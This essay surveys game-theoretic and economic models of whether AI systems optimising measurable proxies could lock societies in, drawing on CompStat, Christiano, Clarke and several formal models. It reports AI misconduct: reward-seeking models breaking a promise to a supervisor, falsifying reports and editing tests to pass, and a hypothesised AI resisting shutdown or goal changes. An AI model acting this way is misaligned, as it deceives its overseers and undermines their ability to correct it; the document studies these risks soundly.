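# Game-theoretic models of whether AI systems that optimise measurable proxies would become locked in

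## AI systems that pursue measurable goals, and what it would mean to be stuck with them

Organisations often pursue a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for their actual goal. A school may track test scores, for example, and a company its quarterly profit. Several researchers on AI risk expect machine learning to make organisations much better at raising proxies than at reaching the goals behind them. They also expect competition to push organisations into handing decisions to proxy-optimising systems, which are AI systems trained or instructed to raise a proxy and left to act with little human review. People would be locked in if they later wanted those decisions back but could not recover them, or could do so only through sacrifices they were unwilling to make. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one way to study how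 likely that is.

### Reported crime and actual crime

Police statistics provide a small-scale example of a proxy diverging from its goal. In 1994 the New York City Police Department introduced CompStat, a management system that combines computer maps of crime with regular meetings where senior officers hold local commanders accountable for their figures. The meetings focus on "index crime", a set of serious offences that includes robbery and burglary. Other forces copied the system, and the New York department publicised a fall of almost 80% in index crime since 1990.

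Part of that fall may reflect altered crime reports. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) analysed survey answers from 1,770 retired New York officers. Among those who retired before CompStat began, 30.3% knew of crime reports that colleagues had changed to make the figures look better, compared with 34.5% of those who retired between 1994 and 2001 and 55.5% of those who retired between 2002 and 2012. Respondents said an officer could split a robbery into a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanours, or record a theft as lost property. The best predictor of whether officers knew of altered reports was how much pressure they remembered to downgrade serious crimes. Their rank, race and gender made no significant difference.

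When CompStat was new, officers felt more pressure to reduce crime and slightly more pressure to report it accurately. Later, the pressure to lower the figures kept rising while the pressure for accuracy fell. Eterno and colleagues suggest that the system worked well at first and turned into a numbers game once crime became hard to reduce further.

It is harder to tell how much the figures misled anyone. The survey relies on retirees' memories, some of them perhaps second-hand, and does not count altered reports. Emergency-room visits for assault in the city rose by 90% between 1999 and 2006 while the police reported a decline, though visits can also rise because more people seek care or because hospitals record injuries differently. The Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* notes that the charge of systematic manipulation is hard to reconcile with Franklin Zimring's research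 on the city's long decline in crime. A committee of former federal prosecutors, which the police commissioner had appointed, found the department's auditing "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). It also wanted outside review and more accountability for supervisors behind "egregious" errors (Morganteen, 2013).

Crime probably fell a great deal, and the figures probably exaggerated the fall. Washington had a similar dispute in 2025. A Republican-led congressional committee accused the city's police chief of pressing commanders to lower their crime numbers, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The committee's Democrats replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration’s Attacks* that every commander had testified to a sustained decrease in crime. The chief could have pressed commanders to lower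 their numbers while crime was also falling.

### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, also includes the gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime among its examples. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, expects AI to widen such gaps. His argument begins with someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, and who can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. This method can't be used to help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he reached the right answer, so the helper has to understand the question.

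Trial and error therefore favours goals that people can measure easily and soon, and machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale. The AI researcher Jason Wei later proposed a similar rule of thumb in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that the easier it is to check a solution to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. This supports Christiano's first premise, but the rule is about training and doesn't address what organisations will do with the trained systems.

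Christiano supposes that people will try to harness AI's power to pursue measurable goals by building proxies for what they care about. Companies aim at profit as a measure of the value they deliver, and police forces aim at fewer complaints and a stronger public sense of security. As optimisation improves, the easiest ways to score better on these proxies stop serving the underlying goals. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and complaints fall because the police suppress them or the public never learns of the failures.

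In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice the problem, improve the proxies and forbid the worst tricks. This stops working, he argues, because as the arrangement grows more complex, repairing it becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. The repair then needs trial and error, which again requires something easy to measure, so the reformers end up with another proxy. Eventually millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, work against any large attempt at reform.

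Christiano does not expect a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people do get richer for a time, and educated people disagree about whether the AI systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. People gradually lose power until they can no longer steer their society, an outcome he calls "going out with a whimper". This outcome requires only that AI systems effectively pursue the wrong quantities. The second part of his essay describes a different danger, in which AI systems seek influence and may cause a sudden breakdown.

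### Clarke's question: why would it last?

Because nothing in this scenario kills everyone, Sam Clarke reasoned in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) that it is an existential risk in its own right only if the bad state lasts. Christiano had said little about why people would fail to stop the trend in time. *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*, an early reply to Christiano, objected more broadly that the first part of his essay gives too little reason to think the scenario likely. Clarke proposed five mechanisms to explain why people might not stop the trend.

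Competition creates a collective action problem in which each actor does better in the short run by using AI, even if all of them would do better by holding back together. Clarke's example is predictive policing. A police chief who sees that the algorithm is biased, but whose career depends on the crime rate, would find it hard to stop using it. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote that it is far from obvious that people would, on reflection, prefer more crime, higher costs and human bias to less crime, lower costs and algorithmic bias. Clarke conceded the point and added that people should also consider the chance that using the algorithm now will entrench it.

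Regulatory capture is driven by the people who profit from optimising a proxy. A chief executive whose company earns more this way has reason to lobby against restrictions, as Facebook did in 2019, when it spent $17 million in Washington.

Joint action is even harder when the evidence is ambiguous and people disagree about whether a problem exists. If AI systems are good at raising proxies, the published numbers will look excellent, and anyone who defends the status quo can cite them. Critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

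Dependency and loss of skills make a technology harder to give up. Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that electricity would make the long-run future worse. People would look for modifications and try to refute the research, but they would hardly give up electricity. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies would probably close most medical and law schools. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an early version of this worry: firms that adopt AI are already cutting the junior jobs where people would learn to check AI work.

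Clarke's last mechanism is opposition from the AI systems. Switching a system off, or changing its objective, usually lowers its score, so a capable enough system may act to prevent either. How far it would go depends on how general it is. A policing system that minimises complaints before the end of each day might offer better protection to people who do not complain, but it would gain nothing from a long campaign to change public attitudes. A more general system could divide its opponents, or cut funding for research into AI that pursues goals people cannot easily measure.

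Clarke thinks competition, capture and ambiguity would lead people to delay, and that dependency and opposition could then make the delay permanent. Shah likewise put most weight on dependency and opposition. Christiano seems to do the same. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to about 100 billion AI "employees", they have no alternative to fall back on, and the AI workforce could stop them anyway.

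In the same discussion, Clarke observed that people who tamper with a measurement tend to get caught, as happened with CompStat in New York, and feared that tampering by machine-learning systems would be harder to detect. Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing officials with them one by one need not make an institution more opaque. Clarke accepted this but thought competition might favour institutions built quite differently around AI, which could be hard for anyone to follow. The disagreement matters because people can't reverse a harm unless they can see it.

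Clarke supported the mechanisms with historical precedents but called the case far from decisive, and listed a game-theoretic model as one way future work could judge how likely lock-in is. Nobody appears to have published a model of the whole scenario, though models of several of its parts exist.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, the best-known later version of this worry, focuses instead on institutions' dependence on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need human labour and thought. As AI replaces these, and competitors displace those who hold back from using it, the institutions drift away from human interests until people's loss of influence is "effectively irreversible".

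Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account feedback only ever makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and they answer that economic power spills over into politics and culture. But the objection still matters for modelling, because a model that omits strikes, boycotts, elections and public disgust will predict lock-in more often than it should.

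### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game in the mathematical sense has players, who make choices; strategies, the choices open to them; and payoffs, numbers that rank the results for each player. Suppose two competing firms each decide whether to keep human review of important decisions or delegate them to a proxy-optimising system. If both keep human review, each earns 4 units of profit. Delegating raises a firm's own profit by 2, through speed and lower costs, and lowers the other firm's by 3, partly through lost customers and partly because manipulative selling makes buyers distrust the whole trade. These numbers are invented for illustration. Each cell of the table gives firm A's payoff first and firm B's second.

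| | B keeps human review | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human review | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| A delegates | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

Firm A earns more by delegating whether Firm B keeps human review (6 instead of 4) or also delegates (3 instead of 1). Delegation is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is A's best choice whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both delegate and earn 3 each, although they would each have earned 4 if both had kept human review.

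That result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call a game with this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. The problem arises because each firm's choice takes 3 units from the other. This loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of one actor's choice that falls on others, and a firm that considers only its own profit ignores it.

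If delegating brings a firm $g$ and costs its rival $e$, each firm delegates whenever $g$ is above zero, but universal delegation leaves both worse off only if $e$ is larger than $g$. If $e$ were 1 instead of 3 in the example, both firms would still delegate, and each would earn 5, more than it earned before. An observer who saw only that every firm had delegated therefore could not tell whether delegation had left them better or worse off.

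Firms need not calculate any of this. In a model with selection dynamics, strategies that earn more than average become more common, because weak firms fail or because managers copy successful rivals. Take a large population of firms that meet in random pairs, and let $x$ be the share that delegates. With the payoffs above, a delegating firm earns $6 - 3x$ on average and a firm with human review earns $4 - 3x$. The lead is always 2. In the standard version of such a model, the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its lead over the population average, which gives

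$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x(1-x).$$

Starting from 1% of firms, delegation passes 99% after about 4.6 units of time, where a unit could be a month or a decade. Delegation spreads because firms that delegate get higher payoffs than firms that don't, but as it spreads, the average payoff, $4 - x$, falls steadily from almost 4 towards 3.

Real actors have more options than this. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, stresses that people learn, communicate and choose whom to deal with, so an equilibrium may hold for a while and then break down when conditions change. Hila's model covers individual users deciding whether to check what an AI system tells them. Each user may reasonably skip the check, but together they weaken shared standards of evidence. Competing organisations face different payoffs, so applying the model's results to them requires further argument.

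### Adoption, harm and the way back

Arguments about this scenario often conflate three claims: that organisations will widely adopt proxies and the AI systems that pursue them, that people will be worse off as a result, and that people will be unable to undo it. Lock-in requires all three, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

The claim that such systems would be adopted has the best support. Competitive pressure is familiar, and CompStat spread without AI. In a 2011 survey, 79% of the American police agencies that responded used it. The two-firm game is mainly an argument for this claim.

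A prisoner's dilemma between firms does not establish wider harm, which needs separate evidence. When two shops undercut each other, both lose profit and their customers gain. The payoff table leaves out customers and citizens, who might gain from a contest that hurts the firms or lose from one that benefits them. Clarke's five mechanisms don't establish harm either, because they assume a bad state and explain why people would fail to escape it. Clarke acknowledged this, and the possible outcomes in the post range from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people corrected the proxies along the way and the systems captured most of what matters. Clarke thought CompStat plausibly did net damage, while the pressure on academics to publish, another proxy with well-known faults, may do more good than harm. Such judgements also depend on what the proxy is compared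 with, as Shah's remark about predictive policing shows.

An equilibrium can sometimes be reversed. Neither firm gains by changing course alone, but the two could sign a binding agreement to restore human review, and each would then earn 4 a year instead of 3. If hiring and training for the return cost each firm 5, the agreement would pay for itself in five years, so the firms would be in a bad equilibrium without being locked in. If the skilled people have gone and the cost is 100, recovering it would take a century, and few boards would sign. New York's police figures could still be corrected in this sense, because officers talked, reporters and academics followed up, and the department could change its audits.

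Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same distinction for humanity as a whole. People delegate decisions all the time and keep the means to revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment, as they define it, requires that people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way of restoring it. They add that a failure to recover by some particular date does not prove permanence, which would require a reason why recovery would remain impossible.

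## How far a measurable goal departs from the real one

In the game between two firms, it is an assumption that a firm's delegation lowers its rival's payoff by 3 units. Every model of the scenario needs a number like this for the gap between a high score on the proxy and progress towards the real goal. If the gap is small, there is no bad state to be locked into. Economists and computer scientists have studied what causes the gap and when it grows.

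### Paying for one task out of several

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in employment contracts. They modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a teacher can drill pupils for a test or encourage their curiosity. A bonus for test results leads the teacher to spend more time drilling and less time encouraging curiosity, even though curiosity matters as much as before.

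Take two tasks, one of which the employer can measure, and a worker who does not mind risk. The best bonus for each extra unit of measured work is then

$$\alpha = B_1 - d\,B_2,$$

where $B_1$ is the value of that unit to the employer, $B_2$ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and $d$ is how much unmeasured work the extra unit displaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra hour of drilling is worth 10 to the school and displaces three-quarters of an hour of other teaching, which is worth 8 an hour. The best bonus is 4, much less than the 10 the drilling is worth. If drilling displaced other teaching hour for hour, and that teaching was worth 12, the formula would give −2, and a school that cannot fine teachers for good results should pay no bonus at all. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why many employers pay a flat wage even when they have a good measure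 of part of the job.

A flat wage works only because people do some of every task without a bonus. A machine-learning system trained on a score has no such habit unless it happens to acquire one in training. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, to a contract that doesn't cover every circumstance. People working under such contracts fill the gaps from the norms and institutions around them, and the paper proposes research on AI systems that could do the same. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also connects the design of reward functions to Holmström and Milgrom's problem.

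The employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model can respond to poor measurement by weakening the incentive, unless competition for talent pushes bonuses up. AI developers often do the opposite and optimise a score as hard as their computing power allows.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a system that optimises an incomplete goal. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes that people value, and the true value $U$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system raises the proxy as far as the world allows. The model makes no other assumptions about how the system does this.

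Their first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it a little without reducing the proxy score, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the system would not have settled in that state. The proof assumes limited resources and a thorough search, but it doesn't assume that the system is hostile.

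A small example shows how the system reaches that final state. Suppose the true value is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, where the attributes $x$ and $y$ are non-negative and sum to at most 100. Because of the square roots, an extra unit of either attribute adds more value when people have little of it. The system maximises $x$ alone and starts from $x = 20$, $y = 60$, with 20 units of resources unused.

| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ | True value |
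|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 12.22 |
| 40 | 60 | 14.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 93.5 | 6.5 | 12.22 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

If the system uses the idle resources first, $x$ doubles to 40 and nothing is lost. As $x$ rises from 40 to 50, the system takes resources from $y$, but people still gain slightly because $x$ was scarcer. Past 50, every transfer removes more value than it adds, and the losses accelerate. More value is lost over the last 6.5 units of $x$ than over the 43.5 units before them.

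Early results from such a system are misleading for two reasons. First, any trial that ends before $x$ reaches 50 will show the proxy and the true value rising together at every step, so even perfect data would support the proxy. Second, people who compare the present with the starting point will still see an improvement well after $x$ passes 50, because the true value doesn't drop below where it began until the proxy has completed 92% of its climb.

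Whether the world ends up better or worse off depends on its starting point as well as the proxy. The system always ends at a true value of 10, so a world that began at $x = 20$, $y = 20$, with a true value of 8.94, would finish better off, though still well short of the 14.14 it could have reached. The outcome also depends on the form of the true goal. If the true value were $\log x + \log y$, it would fall without limit as $y$ approached zero.

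### When a decline is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a general condition for unlimited losses. For every level of true value $u$, the set of states that resources permit and that are worth at least $u$ must be compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or drops the true value below $u$. If this condition holds, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough, then maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. If the condition fails, some proxy avoids this. Diminishing returns are the usual way to meet the condition. In their example, a recommender system's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and resources limit the sum of the squares of all four.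 When the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also ends in a loss.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks the compactness condition misses the point. Neth objects that the second theorem shows only what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. In Neth's two-attribute example, a world that starts with a true value of 4 ends at about 4.25, because the neglected attribute hits its floor before much harm is done. The condition also rules out any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, yet proxies can still do harm when there is such a limit. The square-root example has one, since its true value never drops below zero.

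Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. The starting point of 20 and 60 meets this condition, because the best available value with $y$ at zero is 10, less than the present 12.22. A starting point of 20 and 20 does not. Where Actual Balance holds, fully optimising the proxy must leave people worse off than they are now. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible state has at least one attribute missing from the proxy above its floor. Where only this condition holds, it follows that optimising the proxy misses the best outcome, which is much less alarming.

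This seems a better foundation for a model of lock-in, because it compares the outcome with what people have now. It also makes the hard question empirical rather than mathematical, since whether a hospital or a police force satisfies Actual Balance depends on what its figures leave out and how much of that survives today.

Neth also defines two measures of the damage that could be used in a payoff table. The ideal proxy loss is the best possible value minus the value after maximising the proxy, here 14.14 − 10, or 4.14. The actual proxy loss is today's value minus the value after maximising the proxy, here 12.22 − 10, or 2.22. Suppose that measuring and pursuing the real goal would reduce the best possible value by 3. The result would be 11.14, which is better than the 10 from maximising $x$ but worse than the 12.22 from leaving the world alone.

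These results concern the long run. The theorems don't specify how long the decline takes, and an organisation may replace its system or run out of money before the proxy nears its maximum. Neth concedes that the model, which has no uncertainty and no strategic interaction, is "only a proxy for the phenomenon". The model also covers only some kinds of proxy directly. For example, it doesn't directly cover an easily measured quantity that people don't value but use because it usually accompanies one they do. The first theorem still applies to such a proxy, and suggests why the correlation may disappear once a system starts to optimise it.

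### Correcting the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer remedies. If the system had to keep $y$ at 60, it would stop at $x = 40$ with a true value of 14.07, almost the best possible. But the designer would have to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

People could also revise the proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each revision brings an improvement if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at that moment and the system does not waste resources, change the world too much between revisions, or interfere with people's ability to change its goal. If the system can waste resources freely, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

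The speed limit is easy to underestimate. Suppose the system in the example raises $x$ by 10 a month, another invented figure, and people review it every six months. At the first review $x$ is 80 and the true value is 13.42, about 10% higher than at the start, so they let the system continue. By the second review $y$ has been at zero for four months. With monthly reviews, they would have seen the true value start to fall soon after it did, provided they could measure it.

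Neth doubts that people could know which attributes matter most at each moment, because they would have to measure the very thing they adopted the proxy to avoid measuring. A more modest rule is to stop the system whenever things get worse, which requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling. Even this can fail if the damage arrives late, or if other events change the true value at the same time. The rule also assumes that the system lets people switch it off. Clarke's worries about ambiguous evidence and opposition from AI systems suggest that these remedies could fail just when people need them.

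### Cheap work and expensive checks

People discover a gap between the measurable goal and the real one by checking the work, which costs money. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu build a theory of the AI economy around the costs of automating a task and verifying the result. The cost of automation falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verification falls much less because it depends on human time and experience and on how long the consequences take to appear. They call the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the measurability gap, and they expect it to widen.

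The two costs divide work into four zones.

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it cheaply | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| AI does not do it cheaply | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

This fits the order in which AI products spread. Chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds, came early. Longer and more consequential tasks are harder to check, but the pressure to automate them is at least as strong.

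Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that it then becomes privately rational to deploy AI systems without verification, meaning that the firm profits whatever the effect on everyone else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI system costs the firm 5 per task, and the firm earns 100 from each task whether or not the result is sound. One result in ten is faulty and does 800 of damage, of which the firm bears 100 and other people bear 700. A thorough check costs 60 and catches every fault.

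Without the check, the firm expects to make 100 − 5 − 10 = 85. With it, the firm makes 100 − 5 − 60 = 35, so it skips the check. If everyone's losses are counted, the unchecked task is worth only 100 − 5 − 80 = 15, and the checked one is worth 35. In general, a firm skips a check that costs more than the damage it expects to bear, and society loses whenever that check costs less than the expected damage to everyone. Liability for the full 800 would make this firm check its work, and Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend liability rules for this reason.

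When AI agents use real resources to produce work that satisfies the proxy but not the intention behind it, they create an externality that is easy to miss because the measured output looks fine. The hidden costs accumulate. If this goes far enough, the predicted result is a "Hollow Economy" in which nominal output soars while people get less and less of what they want.

How fast the measurability gap widens depends mostly on the cost of verification. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn against using AI to check AI, because two systems with the same blind spots will approve the same mistakes. They urge investment in better monitoring and in tools that extend what human checkers can do. If these succeed, the gap could stop growing, although the loss of junior training posts makes that harder. Their economic model covers costs and incentives but does not solve a game in which players respond to one another,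 so it explains why one firm would skip verification but not what its rivals would do next.

### Whether current systems pursue proxies

The theorems assume a system that maximises its proxy. Developers train modern language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. A model might learn to do what they want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

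In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model is tracking its grader's preferences. They further trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the copies then behave differently on the same task, each leaning towards its own grader's supposed preference, the model is tracking the grader.

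The researchers did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested. They made the grader's preferences conflict with another authority's, because a model told only what the grader prefers may infer that users prefer it too. Most of the preferences concerned trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is better.

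The method was checked on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority. The measurement mostly distinguished them, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive stages of training) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. Results for conflicts between the other authorities changed little, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply learned the documents better.

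In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it was given any documents. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. A model like this could pass an honesty evaluation only because it had learned that the grader rewards honesty.

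Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. In Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that pursues its proxy, but weaker evidence of how common such models are. The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family on mostly short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The o3 model is also old by now, and for newer models Højmark and colleagues point to reports from developers and evaluators. Anthropic detected internal signs of attention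 to grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, including some in which the model wrote nothing about grading. The evaluation group METR detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

The proxies in Christiano's scenario, though, are profits and complaint figures rather than training graders. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a kind of grader, so a model with this tendency might treat a company's performance dashboard as a grader too, but they did not test that. Such a model's behaviour is hard to predict when no grader is in view.

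### Training for intent

Developers are trying to train models to do more than maximise a score. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, optimising for "immediate approval", and privately deciding what someone really wants. The model is supposed to raise overlooked consequences and then leave the decision to the person.

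If models behaved as OpenAI's revised guidelines describe, much of the gap in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would close, because a system told to raise $x$ would notice the effect on $y$ and ask about it. But the guidelines only state aims, and OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring training methods to change this, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The revision also lets users override the principle on controlling side effects, such as the harm to neglected attributes in the theorems. thezvi regrets this change, though it may make little practical difference.

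To measure how well a model follows the Spec, OpenAI samples the model's responses and uses a language model to grade them. The company checked the scoring rubrics against human judgements, which helps, but the score is still another proxy. A model could score well by producing what the grader rewards, without sharing the values the score is meant to reflect.

Even a system that faithfully did what its user intended would leave part of the gap between the measurable goal and the real one, because the user may intend the measurable goal itself. Clarke's police chief may sincerely want recorded crime to fall, and a system faithful to that intention will lower it. If the system warned the chief that victims were no longer reporting crimes, the chief could still tell it to carry on.

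## Why competing organisations would deploy such systems

A company with rivals may know that a proxy-optimising system neglects something people value and still expect to earn less if it doesn't deploy it. Its decision depends on what it would gain from deploying the system and how much of the resulting harm it would bear itself.

### The adoption game

Suppose $N$ competing firms in an industry each decide whether to deploy a proxy-optimising system. A firm that deploys gains $g$, through lower costs or better figures, but also causes total harm $h$, such as a loss of buyers' trust in the whole industry. All $N$ firms, including the one that caused it, share this harm equally.

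By deploying, then, a firm gains $g$ and loses $h/N$. The harm done by its rivals reaches it whatever it decides, so it can leave that out of the calculation. Deploying is a dominant strategy when $g$ exceeds $h/N$. If every firm deploys, each ends with $g - h$, which is less than zero when $g$ is below $h$. The firms therefore harm themselves collectively whenever

$$\frac{h}{N} < g < h.$$

This example uses the invented numbers $g = 3$ and $h = 10$. With three firms, each would bear 3.33 of the harm from its own system, more than the 3 it gains, so none deploys. With four firms, each would bear 2.5, so all of them deploy. The table shows the choice facing one of five firms.

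| Other firms that deploy | Payoff if this firm deploys | Payoff if it refrains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | −4 |
| 3 | −5 | −6 |
| 4 | −7 | −8 |

In every row the firm does better by 1 if it deploys, so all five deploy and each ends at −7.

Four hundred firms would also end at −7 each, but having more firms raises the amount of harm they will tolerate. Five firms that each gain 3 would deploy any system that does less than 15 in total harm, while a hundred would deploy any that does less than 300. Above that limit, firms hold back without any outside rule, because each firm's share of the harm from its own system would exceed its gain.

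So far, a firm that deploys takes no business from the others. Suppose it also takes business worth up to 2 from rivals that have not deployed, an equal share from each. The first firm to deploy gains the full 2. The last gains no business, because every rival has already deployed, but it stops losing 2 to them. Either way, deploying is now worth 5 to the firm before subtracting its share of the harm. Three firms are now enough to make deploying worthwhile for each, since each bears only 3.33 of the harm it causes, while two firms would be indifferent. Once all three have deployed, the gains in market share cancel out and each firm is again at −7.

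*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes an informal argument of this kind about companies that develop AI. It argues that fear of falling behind makes restraint a losing strategy, and cites OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and restructured to remove limits on its fundraising. But the paper is about the speed of AI development, which is a race for a prize and has to be modelled as a different game.

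### Layoffs as a solved example

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) solves a model with the structure of the adoption game. The harm in this model is lost demand. Workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, and part of the lost spending would have gone to their former employer's rivals.

Each of $N$ identical firms chooses the share $\alpha$ of its tasks to automate. Automating a task replaces a worker who earns $w$ with AI that costs $c$, for a saving of $s = w - c$. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so the cost of integrating the next one rises with the share already automated, as $k\alpha$. Workers spend a fraction $\lambda$ of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction $\eta$ of their lost income through new work or transfers. Owners, in the basic version, spend nothing on these products. Each automated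 task therefore reduces demand for the industry's products by

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w.$$

The firms sell at one price and divide the revenue equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only $\ell/N$. It keeps automating until the integration cost $k\alpha$ reaches $s - \ell/N$. If the firms chose jointly to maximise their total profit, they would stop at $s - \ell$. Unless one of these rates hits zero or 100%, competition raises the automated share by

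$$\frac{\ell}{k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Automating at the competitive rate is each firm's dominant strategy, because automation by rivals lowers a firm's revenue without changing how much the firm would gain by automating one more task. Foresight doesn't change this, since the model already assumes that every firm knows exactly how its layoffs reduce demand.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative example, rescaled to a wage of 100, AI costs 30 per task, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages. Each automated task then saves 70 and reduces demand by 35. With seven firms, the firm that automates the task loses 5 of that 35. The table uses their formulas, with $k$ set to 100.

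| | Firms decide jointly | Seven competing firms | Very many competing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 35% | 65% | 70% |
| Profit gained per task, compared with no automation | 6.1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Workers' income, compared with no automation | 75.5% | 54.5% | 51% |

Both owners and workers would do better if the firms decided jointly how much to automate. With seven firms, competition eliminates about three-quarters of the profit that AI could have brought, and with very many firms, competition eliminates all of that profit. A monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks, because it would bear the entire loss of demand itself.

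If integration costs nothing, the model becomes the adoption game, with $s$ in place of $g$ and $\ell$ in place of $h$. If $s$ lies between $\ell/N$ and $\ell$, firms then automate everything and end up worse off than they would be without AI. This prisoner's dilemma arises only when AI is moderately cheap. If lost demand is 35, the saving must be below 35, so AI must cost more than 65 per task. When AI is cheaper than that, firms deciding jointly would also automate, and competition can at most make them automate too much.

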